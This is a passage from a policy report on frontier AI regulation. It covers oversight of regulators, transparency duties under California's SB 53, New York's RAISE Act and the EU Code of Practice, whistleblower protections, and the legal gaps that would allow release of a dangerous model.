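Regulatory capacity could also do harm even without a jump in AI capability. Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that regulators with new powers may find reasons to use them. They propose oversight by elected politicians, which is sensible but depends on those politicians understanding what they oversee. Watney would therefore give Congress more in-house expertise.

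### What the law already requires

By December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI dealt mostly with information. Winter and Bullock explain that California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their policies for managing catastrophic risks, which turns much of the companies' voluntary practice into a legal requirement. New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

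The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, is more detailed. A developer that follows it must write a safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies with that framework, and must send some of this material to the European AI Office. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for all three laws.

Employees who report problems have some legal protection. SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risks, but only by staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks. Since August 2026, European whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act, though they generally don't cover dangers that don't involve a breach of the law.

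A developer could release a dangerous model legally. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock judged that releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the American public without warning would probably have been legal. The 2 June order did not change this, because developers can decline to take part.
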